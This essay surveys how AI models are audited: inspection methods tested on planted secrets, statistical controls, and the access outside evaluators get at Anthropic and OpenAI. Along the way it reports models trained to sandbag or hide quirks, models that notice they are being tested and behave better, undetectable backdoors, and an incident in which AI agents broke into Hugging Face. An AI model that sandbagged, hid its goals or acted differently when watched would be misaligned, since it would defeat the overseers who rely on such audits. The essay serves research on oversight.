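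| What the investigator had | Correct predictions, no explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

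Gradient methods use the weights to estimate how much the decision would change if each input changed slightly. They helped by 3 to 5 points when the models gave false explanations or had not learned to give any, but asking the models worked better when their explanations were true. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable help. Zhong and colleagues found that most such tools mainly detected which facts the question mentioned, while gradients detected which facts decided the answer.

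If this is right, questioning will work better than inspection in audits of talkative models, and inspection will work better in audits of silent ones. AuditBench's results fit this only partly, because its white-box tools did worst on the models most strongly trained not to confess. But none of those tools was a gradient method, the only kind that helped in Pando.

A medical audit also supports the importance of explanations. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an AI investigator examine 163 models with planted biases about a patient's race, gender or age. One bias made a model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women. Black-box questioning worked best on the models that most often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped with racial bias, but pushing the models towards honesty made the investigator worse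 at finding age bias. A ranking of tools based on one set of secrets may therefore not apply to another.

### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these audits is that a planted secret may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a secret by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The extra training can leave a trace in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. If an investigator subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's, the difference may reveal the subject of the extra training.

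Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions, and planted each quirk by seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, whichever method was used. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8 per cent of attempts on these models, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent across all seven methods.

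Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The oracles' success rate on these models averaged 16.3 per cent. These results suggest that many audits have made inspection look more effective than it is. The best results generally depended on comparing the altered model with an earlier version, which outside investigators often don't have.

A common remedy is to mix unrelated examples into the extra training, so that the secret leaves a fainter trace. An earlier study found that this reliably made secrets harder to detect, but Szablewski and colleagues found no such pattern. In their eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

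Planted secrets can also be unrealistically hard to find. The UK red team trained its sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about when or how to do it. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to work this out in writing, where an investigator could read it. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might also resist further training, which their sandbaggers did not do.

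Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are informative even in an artificial setting. Their rules were simple and depended on at most four clearly labelled facts, so tools that fail there are unlikely to succeed with a real model. The side effects of planting a rule make this argument less convincing. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had made the models worse at conversation and their written reasoning look unnatural.

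Planting the same rules by a gentler method restored much of the models' general ability. Where the recovery was greatest, one white-box tool, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, also became better at revealing the rule. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the failures in Pando. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and it was reversed among the medical models with a gender bias, where the models that were better at conversation revealed less.

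*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. The paper measures how much a tool helps an investigator predict a model's behaviour. This method can work without a planted secret, because anyone can check a prediction by changing the question and running the model again. The method is less useful for a secret that appears only in situations nobody has thought to try.

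## Experiments that test the inspection methods themselves

An audit with a planted secret takes months to prepare. A quicker way to test an inspection method is to apply it to a system that people already understand, or to one with nothing to find. If a mechanic reports a secret compartment in every duck he inspects, including solid wooden ones, we shouldn't trust his report on Vaucanson's duck.

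### Neuroscience tools on a computer chip

The best-known check of this kind tested the methods of brain research. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied them to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Others had already photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped its wiring, so a computer could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings as if they came from an animal's brain.

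The analysis should have found what engineering students learn about how the processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For instance, it may send numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

| Method | What it found | What it got wrong or missed |
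|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 1,565 that none needed, and a few hundred that only some needed | No transistor is specialised for a game; they serve simple functions such as addition |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples had no direct connection with brightness |
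| Checking whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Real influences of the decoder on the status bits and of the registers on the accumulator, another small store | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers and linked two independent parts of the decoder |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock, and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | How the chip carries out an instruction |

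The tools found real structure but did not reveal the design. Removing transistors gave the most instructive result, because a careless researcher could have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor". The game did not start without that transistor, but it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor was there for that game.

Jonas and Kording think the removals would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. AI researchers can often arrange this. The small network that used waves to add did only one kind of sum, which helps explain why Nanda and colleagues could describe it so completely. Jonas and Kording also note that a specific guess would have been fairly easy to test, so someone who suspected the chip contained an adder might have found it. They were testing what standard tools reveal to an investigator without such a guess, and auditors of unfamiliar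 AI models often don't have one.

### Features in untrained networks

A neural network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a good control. If a method seems to find learned concepts in such a network, the result must be wrong.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size.

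Researchers often score features automatically. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Then it reads more passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. If its judgements are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. In the smallest models, features from the random networks scored worse. The researchers also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of every word, so that the same word got different numbers each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore produce low scores, but it does not reliably do so for an untrained network.

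One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and another on "trainers". Descriptions of such features are true in a sense, because even random weights turn the same word into similar activations each time, so a sparse autoencoder can pick the word out again. But the features reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned, just as grain in the duck's neck shows what somebody fed it, not whether it can digest. If features from random networks score as well as features from trained ones, a good score has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence that training produced the feature.

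Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature, and this measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while most features in the random models responded to only one word or a few at every layer. The paper does not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Its original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title identifies the scores as the problem, which is closer to what the experiment showed.

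The problem may be worse for language than for other subjects. An earlier study of networks trained on chess games found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A network has to compute a chess idea such as a fork from the positions of several pieces, whereas a single word already has meaning.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested a great many places in the brain separately, found some where activity seemed to follow the task. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false discoveries. Statisticians have long known that the remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

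*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs similar discipline. It lists many methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. In 2018, for instance, Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and showed that heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced its output could still look sensible.

The paper's own experiments use probes. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. The paper recommends training the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

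p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means that random networks seldom do as well as the real one. If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies can be enough. If none of them matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual limit of 0.05.

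| What the probe tried to read | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was favourable, from BERT, an older language model | Much better in every layer | Not clearly better in any layer |
| Each word's part of speech, from BERT | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place, from a small Pythia model | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

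Words such as "awful" presumably leave a recognisable trace in random activations too, and the probe can learn by itself that they are unfavourable. The probe would therefore have done about as well on film reviews whether or not BERT had learned anything about opinions, so the result doesn't mean that BERT has learned nothing about them.

The test on place names used a different control, in which the random copies kept the trained model's initial representation of each word. A probe that read only those representations already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while the random layers lowered it to about 38 per cent by the end. The model did learn something about geography, but much of what looks like an internal map is already in the word representations before the first layer processes them.

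Other controls include randomising one layer, which shows whether that layer contributes anything, and shuffling the labels, which shows whether the probe could have scored as well by fitting noise. The paper describes doing better than a random network as "a low bar". A feature can pass that test and still have the wrong label. For example, researchers first thought the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

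Some researchers reply that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that most of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity or adding a random baseline, have been statistical controls that people invented one at a time. This is a fair answer about false discoveries. It is less relevant to early exploration, where the aim is to generate hypotheses and a false lead does little harm, and the paper exempts such work from its requirements.

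### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A method can pass every control and still be no better than one that needs fewer resources. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect users with harmful intentions, even when they used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers tested their detectors on jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

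The ordinary probes performed almost perfectly and did better than the detectors that used sparse autoencoders. The team had had good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to help. A probe that reads thousands of raw activations may pick up accidental features of its training examples, such as a favourite phrase of whoever wrote them, and a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do this. After these results, the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

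*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that few earlier studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard alternatives. Most had measured how well the autoencoders rebuilt the original activations, which is a poor guide to their usefulness. The article says it is still reasonable to work on better versions, provided nobody takes this as an endorsement of the current ones.

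The DeepMind test favours probes in one respect, because the researchers had labelled examples of what they were looking for. Training a probe requires such examples, so researchers can't train one for a secret nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can bring up subjects the investigator never asked about, as it did in AuditBench, where features for AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The DeepMind result is therefore strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but much weaker evidence against using them to decide what to look for.

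The success of the probes is consistent with the experiments on BERT because the claims are different. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs to know only whether a request is harmful. A probe that detects this would be worth having even if it worked equally well on a random network. But if the company claims that its *model* recognises harmful requests, the probe's accuracy is not enough evidence, and the company must also run the random control.

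### Many explanations for one network

Even an explanation that passes these controls may be one of many that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this with a network small enough to test a huge number of possible explanations. It had two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

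There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for the pair 1, 0 and the pair 0, 1, and outputs 1 if it finds either.

| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Pair is 1, 0 | Pair is 0, 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
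| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

The two procedures always give the same answer, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Looking inside ought to show which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR alone. They ran every possible part on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

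This abundance arises partly because the same activations can be read in more than one way. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four rows of the table. An inspector who counts 1 or more as "yes" will say that the unit checks for at least one 1, while an inspector who counts only 2 as "yes" will say that it checks for both. Nothing in the unit itself determines which reading is right.

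The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and searching the network for units that behaved like the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they copied the activations for a step from one input into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. (A similar swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".) Both procedures passed the test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to units in the network. A swap can therefore refute an explanation, but when one explanation passes, others may pass too.

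The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for inspecting large language models, which have to use the same units for many purposes.

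However, these are toy networks, and nobody can count every explanation of a large one. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but say somebody would have to show why. That seems reasonable, since the problem got worse with size in their own experiments.

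Part of the difficulty is that networks contain spare routes, so a part that can do a job alone may not be the only part that does it. The 2026 revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units called A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes either unit, the network still works through the other. These results fit the explanation that the network uses A, that it uses B, or that it uses both. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because using A and using B are equally simple.

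The researcher can settle this with a different intervention, giving the network a 0 and forcing A to 1. The output changes to 1, which wouldn't happen if the network used only B. Forcing B to 1 instead also changes the output to 1, so the network can't be using only A, and both units must matter. Better experiments can remove some of the ambiguity, but here the researcher knew which two units to force, and finding the right intervention is usually the hard part in a large model.

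Robert-Houdin did not face this problem. Each part of the duck had one fixed job and the breadcrumb had its own store, so one look was enough. He was also trying to refute a claim, so he didn't need to know which account of the mechanism was correct, because the grain never reached the tail in any account that fitted the parts.

An AI inspector can sometimes reach a conclusion without settling on a single explanation. If every explanation that fits the evidence has the model working backwards from the user's suggested answer, the inspector doesn't need to know which units are involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations they cannot rule out. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is only to predict or control a model. But if a hospital wants to know whether a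 model reasons from symptoms, and only some of the explanations include that reasoning, the hospital still doesn't have an answer.

### How dependable inspection could become

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is optimistic about inspection. In a 2025 essay he complained that there were a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that companies could find one only by trial. If they could look inside a model, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. Inspection would then support claims that a model *cannot* do something, which are the claims behavioural tests are worst at supporting.

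This claim is about what better tools might achieve, so the failures of current tools do not refute it. They do show how much those tools would have to do. A list of a model's dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if it is nearly complete, and a method that finds interesting features may still miss the important ones. Theorists have also proved a limit that better tools would not remove. For certain kinds of network, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains the network can hide a behaviour in it that no efficient examination of the weights will detect.

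Neel Nanda is much less hopeful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He was the first author of the study of the adding network and leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models. He does not expect current research, on inspection or any other method, to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. He still thinks inspection is worth funding as one of several layers of defence. In his view, people have exaggerated its promise partly by holding behavioural tests to a standard of reliability that inspection does not meet either.

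An extra layer of checks adds less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 dangerous models and inspection misses 30. If the failures are unrelated, inspection will catch 14 of the 20 that the tests missed, and 6 will get through. But models that pass the tests may also be harder to inspect. If inspection catches only a quarter of those 20, then 15 will get through. Measuring each method separately can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so audits would have to record which models each method missed.

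In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on models that recognise when somebody is testing them, where adding a pattern to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

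*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interpretation can count as an evaluation of a model only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Some possible result must be able to prove it wrong, other runs and inputs must lead to the same mechanism, and it must predict how the model will behave in new cases.

Their example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose an inspector finds a unit that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the inspector's examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the inspector can't tell whether the unit responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the system is choosing a gender from a profession, which may be an unfair bias. If it responds to men, the system is translating correctly. The inspector can find out by testing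 new sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse, each of which should activate the unit in only one of the two cases.

Lee and colleagues checked four families of methods against their three requirements, and none met all three. They judged that sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations, which did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention maps, which show which words a model draws on, failed all three requirements.

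If interpretations must make predictions, inspection can't replace behavioural testing, because somebody has to run the model on new inputs to see whether the predictions come true. But inspection can help testers choose which inputs to try, even if the explanation it produces is incomplete or is only one of several that fit. A wrong interpretation would then waste some of the testers' time, but would be less likely to give anyone false confidence in the model.

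Fazl Barez, who helped write the proposal, has since led a broader attempt to set standards. In their survey, he and his colleagues say that the field's standards are still evolving, and they propose a common framework for judging claims about a model's internal workings on five dimensions. They also treat Nanda's practical approach and the older goal of complete understanding as two of six legitimate research directions, each with its assumptions and drawbacks.

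## Inspections before release, and who is given access

Developers can't wait for researchers to agree on such standards, because they release new models several times a year. With each model they usually publish a system card, which describes its abilities, faults and safety tests. Most of those tests are behavioural. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is one reason to examine its activations as well.

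### A model that notices the test

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In scenarios meant to tempt it into misbehaving, the model's output sometimes included a remark that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour after such a remark is weak evidence, since the model might act differently if it did not recognise the situation as a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

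Counting the model's remarks about being tested would miss every case in which it recognised a test but didn't say so. To address this, Anthropic's system card reports, researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that go with fake or suspicious situations. They then reran the tests while suppressing those patterns, so that the model would treat the scenario more as if it were real. Suppressing some of the patterns made the model misbehave more often. Part of its good behaviour had therefore depended on something like suspicion, although Anthropic judged that it still compared well with earlier models.

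A tester without access to activations can make a scenario more realistic, but can't stop the model from detecting the remaining signs of a test. The experiment's result is still hard to interpret. A pattern for "this looks fake" may also help a model to recognise a scam or a trap, and a model without it might do harm because it understands less, not because it detects no observer. In AuditBench, a similar intervention to increase honesty made models report faults they didn't have. So the experiment shows that the tests made the model look somewhat better than it was, but not how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

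The problem has persisted since that model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What a developer's safety argument rests on

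The 186-page August report includes a long argument about misalignment, where models pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims. The third is that the model has no undetected severe misalignment affecting its behaviour generally. This is the hardest claim to check because it is about an absence. Anthropic calls such misalignment "very unlikely" and gives four grounds.

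| Ground | How unlikely Anthropic thinks it makes hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

The experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could fail together, because both probably rely partly on tests. A series of models that recognised tests could pass all of them.

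Other claims in the argument are about the company more than the model. Anthropic argues that its monitoring programs, restricted environments for running models, and code reviews would probably catch or contain much of the harm a misaligned model attempted. To check this, an evaluator needs to know which conversations the monitors cover and what happened when a monitor raised an alarm. Nobody can check it by questioning the model or reading its activations.

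Such safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had overlooked in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator may get access to several kinds of material, and each helps with different claims.

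| Access to | What an evaluator can do | What may still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Set new tasks and measure the results | Whether a failure is real or deliberate |
| Written reasoning | Spot remembered answers and admitted shortcuts | Influences the model doesn't write down |
| Activations | Train probes; suppress a pattern and repeat a test | Anything for which nobody has found a pattern |
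| Weights | Trace computations; train the model further to bring out hidden abilities | Which examples taught the model a behaviour |
| Training data and earlier versions of the model | Look for leaked test questions; see what training rewarded | Whether the model uses what it was shown |
| Internal records and staff | Check monitors, incidents and who did the work | Incidents that nobody recorded |

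METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn by querying a model. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, so it was capable of at least those. METR also wanted an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't get one because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still concluded, from the tests, the record of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

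Seth and Sankarapu compare four outside evaluators in their position paper of May 2026. They use an earlier scale with five levels:

1. queries only
2. queries plus documents
3. "grey-box" access, which can include activations and internal logs
4. full access to weights, training data and the training process
5. inspection by a state with legal powers

They place METR, which works under confidentiality agreements, at the first level. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also gets documents. FAR.AI, which attacks models' safeguards, can query models and gets some further targeted access. The UK's AI Security Institute gets grey-box access to some models.

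According to its own reports, METR has had more access than this table indicates. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft and other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For the March 2026 review, METR (2026) lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of the difference arises because Seth and Sankarapu based their levels on what evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025, and left out one-off arrangements. Their main complaint still holds, which is that they found none of the four routinely published reproducible evidence from activations.

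Their scale also has the weakness of ranking documents below activations, even though documents can still be useful to an evaluator who has activations. In METR's reviews of Anthropic, documents changed the judgement.

### What the unpublished examples changed

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, assesses the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and had no special access to the models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

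Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A judgment based on limited capabilities also has to be made again for each stronger model.

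The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Testing the released model wouldn't have helped, because the monitors watch what models do inside the company.

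Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and on one point of method, and METR kept all its conclusions.

A second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

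The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed how close the two numbers were. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

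METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

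In the spring, METR had studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In the autumn METR saw more, but its readers saw a smaller share of what mattered. Like someone who reads about Shieber's secret coin tosses, they had to trust the person who was there.

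Even full publication would not have ended the argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions.

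Two weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had given three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. First, outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release, when the company may already have used it internally for months. A misaligned model could have done damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo's best example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened so early in development that no test of a final version could have caught it.

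OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. A team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers
- that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- that models have not attempted it during internal use
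- that the reasoning behind it would be detectable

An evaluator could learn a lot from training records, behavioural tests, logs and written reasoning without a theory of what any unit in the network does. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, using saved versions of the model and the records of its monitors.

Only Goodfire, the company whose researchers separated memorised text from reasoning, will concentrate on the models' internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders check what OpenAI says about them.

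The rules on publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which is useful because the public can then learn that OpenAI withheld confirmation. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

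Others doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can check it at all. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for accountants.

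METR's record answers part of this. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's autumn reviews were also critical. Friendly evaluators can evidently write critical reports. But the objection about authority stands, because an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave, while a bank can't do the same with its supervisor.

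### What the law requires

The law guarantees very little of this access. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks, and found that independent evaluators, with the access then available, could not fully verify the claims in any of them. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, so some details may be wrong. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but not to let an outsider audit a model before its release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

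Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028. Auditors will be able to establish more if they see logs, training records and activations than if they mostly read policies.

The European Union's AI Act gives the strongest right of inspection to a public authority, the European Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.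 Neither the Act nor the code gives university researchers or customers the right to look inside a model.

Seth and Sankarapu add that a right to inspect is of little use if the law is vague about what the inspection has to show. Article 14 of the Act calls for the people who oversee certain high-risk systems to be able to interpret the systems' output correctly, but it sets no standard for a correct interpretation. A developer could offer a picture of which words the model attended to, and such pictures can be very misleading.

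### The case against opening up

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. The results of an inspection can also be dangerous, since a method that locates the part of a network responsible for refusing harmful requests also shows an attacker what to disable.

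Trade secrets are the other main concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of information that the company won't publish because rivals could use it. This is a fair reason to withhold a training recipe from the public, but a company will be tempted to count too much as a trade secret, and outsiders can't tell when it does. A reasonable compromise is to let evaluators see everything and describe what they had to leave out.

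Inspecting on the premises reduces the risk of theft because nobody has to send the weights anywhere. Anthropic, for example, gives METR's team company equipment and a place to work. This arrangement takes room, staff time and trust, and can serve only a few organisations. It also makes results difficult to repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

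Seth and Sankarapu propose a sealed inspection that would be easier to repeat. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the person running a program on it can't read. In their plan:

1. The developer makes a claim that somebody can test, such as that a model refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons.
2. It supports the claim with a probe that recognises such requests, an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.
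3. An independent body sets minimum standards in advance.
4. The evaluator repeats all three pieces of work inside the enclave, without ever seeing the weights.
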